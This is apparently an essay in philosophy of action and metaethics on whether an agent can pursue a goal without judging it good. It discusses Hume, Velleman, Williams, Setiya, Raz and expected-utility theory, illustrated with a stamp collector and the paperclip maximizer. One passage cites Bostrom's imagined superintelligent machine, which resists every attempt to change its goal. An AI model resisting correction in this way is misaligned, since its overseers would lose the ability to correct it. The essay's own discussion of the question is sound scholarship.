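# Can an agent have a goal without judging it good?

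## Goals, judgements of value and three meanings of "coherent"

A goal is an outcome that an agent works to bring about. Philosophers disagree about whether having a goal involves thinking the outcome good. One view, the guise of the good, holds that whatever people desire or intentionally do appears good to them in some respect. Orsi, in *The Guise of the Good*, traces this view to Plato and Aristotle. Many philosophers who follow David Hume think that wanting a thing and approving of it are separate mental states, so people can want something they don't approve of in any way. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of action (the study of what acting on purpose is) and to metaethics (the study of what moral and evaluative words mean and what, if anything, makes claims that use them true).

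Suppose a stamp collector aims to own every stamp issued in 1890 and also thinks it good to own them. Her aim and her opinion are different things, though they are easy to confuse because people usually have both. She has the aim if she spends her evenings at auctions, sells her car to pay for a rare stamp, and would stop once the set was complete. Someone who admires complete sets but has never bought a stamp could share her opinion. Philosophers dispute whether the collector could have the aim without any favourable opinion of it.

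People tend to blur three things when they talk about goals: the content, the attitude and the verdict. If a collector aims to own every stamp of 1890, the content of her goal is the outcome that she owns them all. The attitude is her aiming at that outcome, which is a fact about her. Other people can have different attitudes to the same content. A dealer may believe that she already owns them all, and her husband may fear that she one day will. A verdict is an assessment of the goal as good, silly, harmless or wicked, and it can come from her or from an onlooker. Her brother may think the goal a waste of a life and still describe it accurately.

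### Descriptive, evaluative and normative claims

A descriptive claim, such as "She owns 212 stamps of 1890", is about what is, was or will be the case, but not about whether it is good or ought to be. An evaluative claim, such as "It would be good if she completed the set", is about whether something is good, bad, better or worse. A normative claim, such as "She ought to bid on Friday", is about what someone ought to do or has reason to do. An agent who accepts an evaluative claim makes a judgement of value.

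"She thinks it good to own them" is a descriptive claim, though the word "good" can make it look like a value judgement. It describes her opinion and can be true whether or not that opinion is right.

Evaluative and normative claims are closely related, and philosophers have based ethics on each. Darwall (2003), in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, contrasts G. E. Moore, who in 1903 took "good" as the basic notion and held that the right action is the available one that would produce the most good, with Henry Sidgwick, who took "ought" as basic. The two kinds of claim are distinct, since someone could think it good for a set of stamps to be complete and also think that nobody has any reason to spend money on it. Darwall sides with Sidgwick, and adds that for any goal we can state without normative words, it remains logically open whether we should pursue it. For example, a person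 may fully understand what it is to own every stamp of 1890 and still ask, without confusion, whether to pursue that goal.

The best-known remark on this gap comes from Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume writes that in every system of morality he had met, the author reasons for a while in the ordinary way, proving the existence of God or making observations about human affairs, and then switches without notice from "is" to "ought". Hume thought the change imperceptible but "of the last consequence". Since an "ought" expresses some new relation, he argues, the author must explain it and also give a reason why it could follow from entirely different claims, which seemed to Hume "altogether inconceivable". Darwall, like many readers, takes Hume to hold that no "ought" follows from any "is". In the passage itself,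 Hume only demands a reason, though he plainly doubts that he will get one.

Hume's observation rules out moving directly from "she aims to complete the set" to "she ought to complete it", but not to "she thinks it good to complete it", because her aiming and her thinking it good are both descriptive facts about her. Someone could accept everything in the passage and still believe that nobody aims at anything without seeing some good in it.

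### What "good" can mean

Whether the collector must see her goal as good depends on which sense of "good" is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) starts from ordinary sentences that use the word in different ways, such as "pleasure is good", "it is good that you came", "it is good for him to talk to her" and "that is a good knife".

Some things are good as a means. Money, the stock example, is good because it leads to other things, such as a house near a decent school, and these may in turn be good only for what they lead to. The usual argument is that this chain must end in something that is good not just for what it leads to. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing this distinction between means and ends with the distinction between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. A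 collector might value the stamp from her grandfather's last letter as an end, although it gets all its value from where it has been.

Other things are good for someone. Calling something good for a person is usually a claim about that person's welfare, and it need not be a recommendation. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, points out that a steely heart and a steady aim are good for a man who hopes to make his living as an assassin, but that this gives nobody a reason to train him.

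A thing can also be good of its kind, as a good knife is. Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), argued that "good" always works like this. If he sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper sight sees that it is a car, together they can work out that it is a red car. They could not work out that it is a good car in the same way, because "good" has no sense here apart from "car". Calling something good of its kind also doesn't endorse it, so Geach can call a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat without commending him.

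Something can also be good without qualification, which philosophers call good *simpliciter*, as when we say it is simply a good thing that this happened. Geach thought the phrase was empty. He says Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but that it is senseless to ask whether it was a good event. Korsgaard keeps the idea but holds that nothing is good unless it is good for someone. In her view, to call an end "just-plain-good" is to have decided that it is worth pursuing, at least where some right action would achieve it. Abma's *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter* surveys the continuing debate over whether final value is goodness for someone, goodness *simpliciter*, or both.

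"Good by the agent's lights" means good in the agent's own view, and is not a separate kind of goodness. Orsi describes getting up from his desk to put drops in his tired eyes. Picking up an irritating saline solution by accident would have been a mistake of fact, and choosing a powerful antibiotic while ignoring its side effects would have been a mistake of practical rationality. In either case, he would still have seen a point in what he was doing. According to the guise of the good, seeing the drops as good means seeing their use as worth the trouble, not just noticing that a doctor prescribed them. "Good" here stands in for something more specific, such as beneficial, agreeable, beautiful or the lesser evil.

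Judging a goal good need not mean judging it morally good. Tenenbaum (2013) points out in *Guise of the Good* that an agent unmoved by moral considerations may still act on what seems to him good without qualification. For example, a collector who embezzles to pay for her stamps can know that embezzling is wrong and still see plenty to like in it.

### Belief, desire and reasons

The collector believes that a dealer in Lyon has the last stamp she needs, and she desires to own it. In philosophy, "desire" often has a broader meaning than in ordinary speech. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes a technical use in which the word means any mental state that motivates. In this sense, a man who goes to the dentist desires to go, even if he dislikes going.

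Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe supplied the standard illustration in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake, but if they don't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. Beliefs are like the record because they have to match the world, while desires are like the list because the world has to match them.

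Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, connects this directly with goals by treating a motive as a state of mind that embodies having a goal. Someone who finds that the world does not fit a motive has ground for changing the world, whereas someone who finds that it does not fit a belief has ground for changing the belief. When the collector sees a gap in her album, she should stop believing that the set is complete, but she has no similar ground to stop wanting it complete.

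It is less clear that direction of fit can define the two states. Smith later proposed that a belief tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the contrary content, while a desire tends to endure and to dispose the person to act. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) reply with counterexamples. A driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan really wants her team to win, but loses that desire when the team starts losing. One could try to repair the definition by counting only perceptions that the person takes to be accurate, but taking a perception to be accurate is itself a belief, so the definition would be circular. The objection seems right, but the contrast is still usable, and Sobel and Copp themselves agree that belief and desire are subject to different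 norms.

The shopping story does not mention goodness, but this settles little, because a defender of the guise of the good can accept the whole story and add that the man must have seen something good in whatever he put on the list.

A final goal is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. If the collector plans to sell the set at a profit, owning it is not her final goal. Whether a goal is final depends on how the agent pursues it, not on its worth.

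"Reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts, while a normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting. Smith, borrowing an example from Bernard Williams, imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and drinks from a glass that holds gin and petrol. He has a motivating reason to drink but, we would say, no normative reason to drink what is in the glass. Someone can also have a normative reason that does not motivate them. Derek Parfit imagines jumping into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice was a reason not to jump, but it could not motivate him because he did not know about it.

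The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* words the distinction slightly differently, defining motivating reasons as those that the agent takes to favour and justify her action. This definition includes a favourable judgement, so adopting it partly settles the dispute about goals. Defining a motivating reason as "the consideration on which someone acts" leaves the dispute open.

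### Is such a goal coherent?

Readers can easily imagine what a collector sees in stamps. The paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent whose goal lacks that obvious appeal. It always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, so its decisions depend only on questions of fact. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes an early version, a machine far cleverer than any human whose only goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips. The machine resists every attempt to change that goal. Bostrom was writing about the danger of building such a machine, but the example matters to the theory of goals because nobody in it, including the agent, has to call paperclips good.

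People who ask whether a goal like that is coherent may be asking any of these questions:

- Is the content consistent and definite?
- Can an agent have the attitude without a judgement of value?
- Does the pursuit make sense, or have a justification, from the agent's own point of view?

Consistency of content is the easiest to test. The goal "to own every stamp of 1890 and to own no stamps" is inconsistent. "To own lots of stamps" is consistent, but too vague to determine when the collector has succeeded. "As many paperclips as possible" sounds definite, but it doesn't settle whether one paperclip that lasts ten years is better than five that last a year each. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky settles this by giving the agent a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent the agent's preferences. The function multiplies the number of paperclips by the time each one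 lasts, so the single paperclip scores ten and the other five score five in total. Someone still has to define a paperclip. Even a complete definition of the goal would leave open whether any agent could aim at the outcome without thinking it good.

On the question about the attitude, a strict defender of the guise of the good can say one of two things about the maximizer. Either it sees some good in paperclips, whatever its designers had in mind, or it does not really want them and only behaves as if it did. Someone who separates wanting from approving can accept that the maximizer wants paperclips without seeing any good in them.

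From the agent's point of view, we can ask whether a pursuit makes sense given her goal, and whether the goal itself makes sense. Smith similarly distinguishes what people ought to do given what they already want from what they ought to do *simpliciter*. Given the collector's goal, bidding on Friday makes sense. Other things being equal, someone who wants an end and believes that a certain step will achieve it ought to want to take that step. Smith adds that he wants money and could get it by killing his wife for the insurance, but is surely not irrational for having no desire to do so. None of this shows that the collector has any reason to want the set. If she wants it for its own sake and sees nothing good in it, she may be unable to say why she wants it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a defect in her or just the point at which explanations of this kind end.

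A small example from Anscombe helps to separate these questions. She imagined a man who says that he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. If he then explains that philosophers have taught that anything can be an object of desire, his reply, she wrote, is "fair nonsense". Tenenbaum observes that a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, and so arguably not the right sort of thing for anyone to want, strictly speaking. That would be a fault in the content of the want, which we could fix by changing it to "to hold a saucer of mud". If the want still seems like nonsense after that change, the complaint must be either that nobody could want this without seeing some good in it, or that he could want it but the wanting would make no sense, even to him. Tenenbaum notes that opponents can insist that such wants are unusual but perfectly coherent, but it is hard to tell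 how much they are denying until they say which of the questions they are answering.

Agents with different goals may also mean different things by "good". Suppose the paperclip maximizer calls an outcome good when it contains more paperclips, and the stamp collector calls it good when her set is complete. They might be contradicting each other, or each might be saying something true about its or her own purposes and not disagreeing at all. Korsgaard draws here on John Rawls's distinction between the concept of justice and rival conceptions of it. People with different principles of justice really do disagree, because their principles answer the same question, how to share the benefits and burdens of living together. Korsgaard thinks conceptions of the good also answer a shared question, which is what ends to pursue. This works for people who recognise the question as their own. It is much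 less clear whether a stamp collector and a paperclip maximizer face the same question or two different questions that use the same word.

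## The view that wanting something does not involve judging it good

Philosophers who separate wanting from approving think that the stamp collector could stop admiring the complete set of 1890 and still want it as before. Most of them start from the Humean theory of motivation, which Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes as more or less standard in the philosophy of mind. According to this theory, no belief leads a person to act without a separate desire. The collector may believe that the dealer in Lyon is selling the last stamp she needs, and selling it cheaply, but she will stay at home unless she wants something that a visit would get her.

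### Why a goal needs a desire

The best-known argument for the theory comes from Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. It relies on direction of fit:

1. Someone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to match.
3. To be in a state that the world has to match is to desire something.

It follows that nobody has a motivating reason without a desire. The desire is only part of the reason, because the agent also needs a belief about how to get what she wants. The collector's reason for flying to Lyon consists of her desire to own the stamp and her belief that flying there is a way to get it.

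"Desire" has to cover hopes and wishes here, since they are also states that the world has to match, but it sounds odd to call them all desires. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith therefore borrows the broader term "pro-attitude" from Donald Davidson. The notes also warn that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, the claim that there is a desire behind every action is trivial. For Smith, though, a desire has to be a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. A tic doesn't qualify, because it can move someone's arm but doesn't dispose him to try another route when something blocks the first one.

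The argument bears on approval only indirectly. If thinking the set good is a belief, it has to match the world, so by Smith's steps it can't be the state that gives the collector her goal. But two states can be distinct even though nobody has one without the other. Grief isn't a belief, yet nobody grieves for a friend she believes to be alive and well. A defender of the guise of the good can therefore accept all three steps and add that every desire comes with a favourable opinion. Philip Pettit replied to Smith within the year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that his arguments neither make the central issue clear nor settle it in the Humeans' favour. One can also resist Smith's argument by saying that a belief about what is good has both directions of fit at once, an idea David Lewis tried to refute in 1988 with a proof from decision theory.

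So Smith's argument separates desire from belief, and someone who wants to separate it from approval has more to do.

### Looking at a watch

J. David Velleman took on that further task in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), which has the same title as Orsi's survey. He complained that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who never does anything on purpose unless he sees value in it. He wanted a moral psychology with room for the disaffected, the silly and the satanic. His main argument, though, is about what kind of state a desire is, and it starts from an ordinary case.

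A man wants to know the time, believes that looking at his watch will tell him, and so looks at his watch. Velleman calls this the story of motivation. The content of the man's desire is that he knows the time, and the content of his belief is that looking at his watch would tell him. Neither content includes a judgment in favor of looking. Someone who dreaded knowing the time could have the same two thoughts and not look. The first man looks because he is *for* knowing the time, which is a fact about his attitude and not part of its content.

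In the story of rational guidance, by contrast, a reason is a proposition whose truth would justify an action, and a person acts for that reason only if he grasps it and its justifying force influences him. Velleman compares this to inference, where premises support a conclusion whatever anyone feels about them, and a person who reasons well responds to that support.

One action could have both kinds of explanation, each of them partial. But philosophers have tended to treat each explanation as complete, so they have tried to reduce one to the other. Noncognitivists reduce guidance to motivation. They hold that a consideration recommends an action only in the sense that, given what the agent wants, believing it inclines him to act. Velleman objects that this reverses the ordinary view that reasons move people because they justify actions.

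Davidson took the opposite approach and made being moved by a desire look like being guided by a reason. In his example, a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. Davidson points out that nothing interesting follows from "I improve the taste of the stew" and "Adding sage will improve its taste", because these premises leave out the cook's approval. Adding the premise "I want to improve the taste" doesn't help, since it only describes the desire, and the cook needs to express the desire in a form he can reason from. Davidson's solution is to express it as an evaluation, such as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". The cook now has premises that support adding sage, so when his desire moves him, he is also following a reason. If all desires are like this, everyone who acts on a desire has judged something good.

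Velleman replies that young children want things long before they have the concept of being worth wanting. Adults have to teach them that concept, and he asks how anyone could do so except by disciplining desires the child already has. Davidson may have seen the difficulty, because he often calls the value judgement the "natural expression" of the desire rather than its content. But then a desire could move a cook who could not express it and had no thought that would justify adding sage. Davidson would have avoided the problem about children by giving up the rational guidance he set out to capture.

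A more careful version, which Velleman finds in the work of Dennis Stampe, locates the goodness in the *way* a person wants something. Someone who believes that it is raining regards this as true. He doesn't need a further belief that "It is true that it is raining". If he did, he would need another belief about that one, and so on without end. In the same way, perhaps, someone who wants rain regards it as good without having any thought about goodness. A child can do this, and the justification is available to the agent again because it lies in the attitude itself.

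Velleman accepts this use of "good" if the word means only "to be brought about", which is just another name for desire's direction of fit. He denies that regarding something as good in this sense is a judgement of value.

### What belief has and desire lacks

His argument depends on a comparison with attitudes that resemble belief. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the dealer in Lyon is honest regards this as true, and so does someone who daydreams about it. Both treat the dealer's honesty as a fact about some real or unreal situation, not as something to bring about, but neither has judged that the dealer is honest. So a state can have the same direction of fit as belief without being a judgement.

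Velleman distinguishes belief from assumption and fantasy by how people take up and drop each attitude. They accept an assumption for as long as it helps the argument, and a fantasy for as long as it excites or consoles them. They accept a belief when the evidence seems to show that it is true, and tend to give it up when the evidence turns against it. This is what he means by saying that belief aims at the truth. It also explains why one belief can justify another. If the collector believes that the dealer is in Lyon or Paris, and believes that he isn't in Paris, she is justified in concluding that he is in Lyon. Merely fantasising both things would not justify her in concluding anything.

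Desire would be a judgement of value only if it had a similar aim, with people forming and dropping their desires in a way designed to track what really is to be brought about. Velleman tests this by comparing desire with other attitudes that have the same direction of fit. A person can wish for something that seems impossible, and can hope for something that already seems to be the case, but he can desire only what seems to him a possible future outcome. Velleman concludes that desire aims at the attainable and not at the good, and that it can no more justify an action from the agent's own point of view than fantasy can.

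He restates the point with a variation on Anscombe's shopping list. A list headed "Things in stock" may record what is on the shelves, or it may be a checklist for someone about to go and look. A list headed "Things to buy" may set out what the household needs, or it may be a daydream that somebody wrote to make a lottery ticket more exciting. The heading shows the direction of fit, but not whether the writer was trying to get anything right.

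Velleman does not deny that desires can give people reasons. A man's desire to know the time may be a reason for him to look at his watch. But the desire may move him without his being aware of it, and in that case the reason exists but does not guide him.

The account also leaves room for perverse desires. Nobody can believe the proposition "I am five inches taller than I really am", because it is plainly false, though anyone can assume it for the sake of argument. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at the truth, it would be equally impossible to want something under the description "worthless". Velleman thinks that people sometimes do want things under that description, but his argument requires only that the concept of desire doesn't rule this out.

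The step about the attainable is the least secure part of the argument, and Velleman presents it as a hypothesis. He looks for desire's aim in what distinguishes desiring from wishing and hoping. If all three aimed at the good, comparing them would not reveal that aim. Some desires also seem to respond to apparent merit. A woman looking forward to a film may stop wanting to see it when a friend tells her it is dull. Velleman can accept this, since he is asking what a state must be like to count as a desire at all, and she might have gone on wanting to see the film. But such cases do make the comparison with fantasy too strong as a description of most people's desires.

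His main negative point has survived better. Raz, a leading opponent, agrees in *On the Guise of the Good* (2008) that it is not enough for agents to treat some feature of an action *as if* it made the action good. Defenders of the thesis have to say that agents really believe there is some good in what they do, even if they aren't thinking of it at the time. Raz says this only about intentional action and leaves desire aside. He says that adults credit children with beliefs and concepts the children only partly have, and that this helps them learn. That may be true of a six-year-old learning to talk about fairness, but it is harder to accept about a toddler reaching for a biscuit, who seems to want it as fully as anyone could.

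### Williams's extra step

Bernard Williams also argued that wanting falls short of approving, but without relying on a theory of belief. He does so in about a page of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), while criticising the Kantian project of deriving morality from the nature of rational agency. One argument of this kind starts from the premise that an agent must think the outcomes he wants are good. He needs freedom to secure them, so he must think his freedom is good too, and it seems to take little more to show that he must respect the freedom of others. Williams objects to the first premise, saying that to go from wanting something to thinking it good is to take "an extra step".

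Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* explains why wanting something might not require judging it good. According to Williams, the idea that something is good implies a perspective, however hazy, from which more than one agent could acknowledge it as good. But someone can have a purpose without supposing that anyone else could or should see its value. A defender of the requirement may reply that the person must at least think success would be good *for him*. But that judgment involves his longer-term interests, and many wants don't. For example, a man can want to kick a stone along the pavement without having any view about how this fits into his life.

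The obvious reply is that Williams demands too much of "thinking good". Kicking the stone might merely *seem* good to the man, as a stick in water seems bent, without his judging that it is. Orsi answers that the problem lies in "good", not in "thinking". Kicking the stone would still have to seem good in some way, and both ordinary kinds of goodness extend beyond the immediate want. One could invent narrower kinds, such as being good only here and now, but these look like devices for rescuing the theory. It doesn't help to say that the good in kicking the stone is just that the man finds it good, because we would still have to ask what he finds good in it.

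Orsi's defence of Williams is not wholly convincing on immediate wants. He argues that seeing even a fleeting pleasure as good for oneself in some respect means seeing it as making one's life better in that respect. But people seem able to count the warmth of a bath in its favour without thinking about their lives at all. If being pleasant is already a way of being good, as most defenders of the guise of the good would say, very little more is needed to get from finding the bath pleasant to judging it good. Orsi admits that his arguments rest on intuitions about cases, and we might reasonably give those intuitions up if the guise of the good explained action better than its rivals do.

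He is more confident in an argument drawn from Williams's remark that a person might put all the value in his life into satisfying one desire. Someone might put all value into a spiritual, celibate life and also desire sex. If desiring something always involves seeing value in it, this person also puts some value into sex, and the description of him is false. Yet the description seems to make sense. We would naturally say that his motives conflict but his values do not.

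A defender of the guise of the good can also challenge this argument by saying that the celibate does see some good in sex, which is why it tempts him, and that "all value" exaggerates his devotion. Orsi concedes that simply asserting that a person can desire something he places no value on might beg the question, but he thinks the argument at least shifts the burden of proof. He also suggests a looser form of the guise of the good that could accommodate it. Perhaps we can understand someone as an agent only if he sees good in some of what he wants, but he need not see good in all of it. The collector could then want her stamps without seeing any good in them, as long as she saw good in other things she wanted. This looser form would still require the paperclip maximizer to see good in paperclips, because it has only one final goal.

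### The man who fled the fire

Kieran Setiya raises another objection to the guise of the good, starting from a point its defenders accept. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it, one that asks for the agent's reason. Setiya argues that we confuse a consideration that explains an action with one that justifies it if we add, as seems natural, that the agent must regard her reason as a good one.

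Metapsychology's review of Setiya's 2007 book *Reasons without Rationalism* quotes the principle he starts from: when someone is acting intentionally, there must be something he is doing intentionally, and not merely trying to do, in the belief that he is doing it. In Setiya's view, a person who acts for a reason must also have a belief about why he is doing it. It doesn't follow that he has any belief about whether the reason is good.

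*No Sympathy for the Devil* (Wright, 2020) quotes an example from Setiya (2010). A father runs out of a burning house in his underwear and, when someone asks why, answers that the house is on fire. The other person points out that his family is still inside, so the fire is a reason to rush upstairs and rescue them, not to look after himself. The father agrees. He says he can't justify what he is doing and that the danger is not a reason for him to flee, but that it is still the reason for which he is fleeing.

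The father's last remark does not sound contradictory. But it would be a contradiction if acting for a reason required believing that the reason counts in favour of the action.

The story is less decisive than the distinction behind it. Someone who thinks wanting does involve judging good can reply that the father sees something good in fleeing, namely that he will live, and that shame makes him overstate the case when he says the danger is no reason at all. But this reply doesn't defeat Setiya's point, because "I am running because of the fire" and "The fire counts in favour of my running" are different beliefs, and the first doesn't entail the second. The first belief may still not be enough for acting on a reason, since people can often explain things that merely happen to them.

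Raz presses this objection. He imagines that Jill has killed Jim, and that three explanations could all be true: she was jealous of him, a sudden rage made her do it, and she did it to inherit his money. Jill might know all of this about herself. But only the inheritance explains why she decided to kill him and did not resist the urge. Jealousy or rage could also explain why she lost control and killed him by accident. Raz argues that when someone acts for a purpose, at least one explanation must be like the inheritance, in that it shows what the agent took to be good about the action. He thinks that Setiya's account cannot distinguish this kind of explanation from the others.

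Raz is right that the explanations differ, but a Humean can describe the difference without mentioning value. "In order to inherit" presents the murder as a means to a goal, whereas "because she was jealous" does not. Raz would answer that Jill also weighs the inheritance against other things. If she learned that she would never sleep again after the murder, she would have to decide whether the money was still worth it. The Humean can say that two of her desires would then compete, but still needs to explain how Jill *settles* the competition rather than waiting to see which desire turns out to be stronger.

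Raz also doubts that he and Setiya disagree as much as they appear to. He reads Setiya as holding that people who act rationally act under the guise of the good, and that only irrational agents sometimes fail to. Raz allows exceptions to his own thesis, provided that what makes a case an exception also makes it a defective example of intentional action. He could treat the father as such an exception, but he would then be conceding that a person can act for a purpose without seeing any good in it, even if only when something has gone wrong with that person.

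Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of desire suggests a different reply to Setiya. A review of his book *Appearances of the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his claim that desiring something is the same as its appearing good to the agent. An appearance can persist even when we know it is false, as an optical illusion does. Fleeing could therefore appear good to the father while he sincerely denies that the danger gives him any reason to flee. Tenenbaum also calls the good the "formal end" of desire, meaning that we must ascribe this end to anyone who desires at all, just as we must ascribe the aim of truth to anyone who has beliefs. On this view, Setiya is mistaken to look for a separate belief that the reason is a good one.

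This reply fits the father's desire better than it fits his running. According to Orsi's survey, also called *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum takes an intention to be an all-out judgement about what one ought to do. The father is running intentionally but seems to have made no such judgement. Tenenbaum would have to say either that the father judged in favour of fleeing when he set off and what he says does not yet reflect that judgement, or that he doesn't fully mean what he says.

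Wright replies that Setiya's account concerns people who are already acting, whereas reasons play their role earlier, in deliberation. In her example, she switches on her desk lamp without deliberating, because her eyes are straining in the dark. If she had deliberated, she would have counted the strain as relevant, and in her view the only considerations relevant to deliberation are those that bear for or against an action. So she would have treated the strain as a normative reason. That is plausible, but it is less clear that it settles what she does think as she reaches for the switch. Setiya's father might have gone upstairs if he had stopped to deliberate, which suggests that what people would think if they deliberated may differ from what they think when they act without deliberating.

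### How an act makes sense to the person who does it

People who separate wanting from approving still need to explain why an action makes sense to the person doing it, which the guise of the good was meant to explain. Orsi's desire to rest his eyes and his belief that the drops will help may be all that an observer needs to explain why he uses them. But using them also makes sense to Orsi himself, and the guise of the good offers a simple explanation, that he sees something good in doing so. Orsi notes in his survey that even Setiya, who rejects the guise of the good, recognises its potential to supply something missing from belief and desire alone.

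The Humean has a good explanation of why taking the means to a goal makes sense to an agent. Flying to Lyon makes sense to the collector because she wants the stamp and believes the dealer there has it, and she needs no opinion about the value of stamps to see the connection. This explanation does not extend to her final goal, which is not a means to anything else. If someone asks why she wants the complete set and she says only that she does, she has reported her desire without making it any easier to understand.

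A judgement of value may not make an action any more intelligible than a desire does. Setiya argues that merely seeing an action as good does not make it intelligible, and "because it's good" does seem about as uninformative as "because I want to". Boswell, defending the guise of the good, replies that the action must appear to have some more substantive merit, presumably such as being restful or fun. A Humean may then wonder whether the explanation needs to mention merit at all. If a man uses eye drops because he wants to rest his eyes, the descriptive claim that the drops will rest them may be enough to explain his action.

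Velleman goes further and suggests that an action can make sense to someone without seeming good to him. A man in despair may stay at home with the shades drawn because worthwhile activity seems absurd to him. He still cares about doing what makes sense, but what makes sense to him is to do nothing good. But his inaction makes sense to him because of a mood that most people recognise, and the collector who wants her stamps for their own sake may be in no particular mood. Anyone who thinks the collector sees no good in her stamps must either find another way that her goal makes sense to her or accept that people can devote years to a goal that makes no sense to them.

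## An agent whose decisions turn only on questions of fact

We may never be able to tell from watching the stamp collector whether she sees any good in her stamps, because she may not know either. An imagined agent is easier to examine, because we can write down everything its decisions depend on and check whether the list includes an evaluative claim.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky begins by supposing that powerful aliens credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. Working out how to make lots of paperclips would pose no special intellectual difficulty. We would ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. We would also grow and eat food, since starving people make few paperclips. We could do all this without thinking that paperclips are good.

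Yudkowsky then argues that if people can answer those two questions for money, there could be an agent that answers them and acts on the answers without being paid, because it wants paperclips. (His title refers to the broader claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.) A defender of the guise of the good will object that the paid paperclip makers saw something good in the money, though not in the paperclips, and Yudkowsky has removed the money. So the argument depends on whether the unpaid agent must see something else as good.

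### What the axioms require

Decision theorists describe an agent's choices with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In the simplest kind, only the order of the numbers matters. If the collector prefers a mint copy of a stamp to a damaged copy, and a damaged copy to none, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. We can't tell from either set of numbers whether she would give up a damaged copy for a gamble on a mint one.

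In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to score outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), their method is to find a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent ranks equally with the middle one. Suppose the collector is indifferent between a damaged copy for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of a mint copy and a 1/4 chance of nothing. If nothing scores 0 and a mint copy scores 1, a damaged copy scores 3/4. A scale from 1 to 5 would put the damaged copy at 4 and represent the same preferences.

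The expected utility of a gamble *L* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as always preferring the gamble with the higher expected utility if, and only if, its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
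- Transitivity: if it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, then it ranks some gamble between A and C exactly level with B.
- Independence: if it ranks B at least as high as A, it still does so when each is the prize in a gamble that has the same chance of paying out and otherwise gives C.

The axioms require the agent to have a consistent ranking of outcomes, but none of them mentions stamps, money or any other particular outcome. The usual defence of transitivity also appeals to consistency. Suppose the collector would swap stamp A for stamp B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A. After three trades she has her original stamp and one dollar less, so she is worse off by her own standards, whatever the stamps are really worth.

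Even the best-known dispute about independence is about whether choices are consistent with each other. In a variant of an example that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets now pay nothing under either option. This leaves 34 tickets that pay $2,400 or 33 that pay $2,500, and many people now choose the $2,500. Independence rules out this pair of choices, because in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. Philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational to choose this way, but they can argue about that without asking whether money is worth having.

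A utility function also doesn't mark where outcomes start to be good. Its zero is arbitrary, so the same numbers could describe a traveller who thinks the top-ranked holiday is wonderful and another who thinks it is only the least bad option. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal nature of their function, meaning the information in the gaps between its numbers, had any normative significance.

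According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement, typically that one option is better or more desirable than another, and think that this judgement explains the agent's choices. It would therefore be too quick to conclude that preferring one thing to another involves no judgement of value. The encyclopedia's separate entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, notes other readings of "utility", which Jeremy Bentham used for pleasure or happiness and John Broome uses for how good outcomes objectively are. The mathematics is the same on all these readings, so it allows for an agent that judges nothing good but doesn't show that there could be one.

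The paperclip maximizer ranks policies by the number of paperclips it expects from them. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if 100 is more than 90 and 90 is more than 80, then 100 is more than 80. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is, so the agent doesn't need to judge paperclips good to have such preferences.

### A choice between two policies

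Suppose the agent can follow policy A, which has a 0.9 chance of producing 100 paperclips and otherwise produces none, or policy B, which has a 0.5 chance of producing 200 and otherwise produces none. The expected numbers are:

$$A: \; 0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 0 = 90$$

$$B: \; 0.5 \times 200 + 0.5 \times 0 = 100$$

The agent picks B. Its decision depends on these premises:

1. Policy A has a 0.9 chance of producing 100 paperclips and otherwise produces none.
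2. Policy B has a 0.5 chance of producing 200 paperclips and otherwise produces none.
3. No other policy is available, and each paperclip would last equally long under either policy.
4. The agent takes whichever policy has the highest expected number of paperclips.

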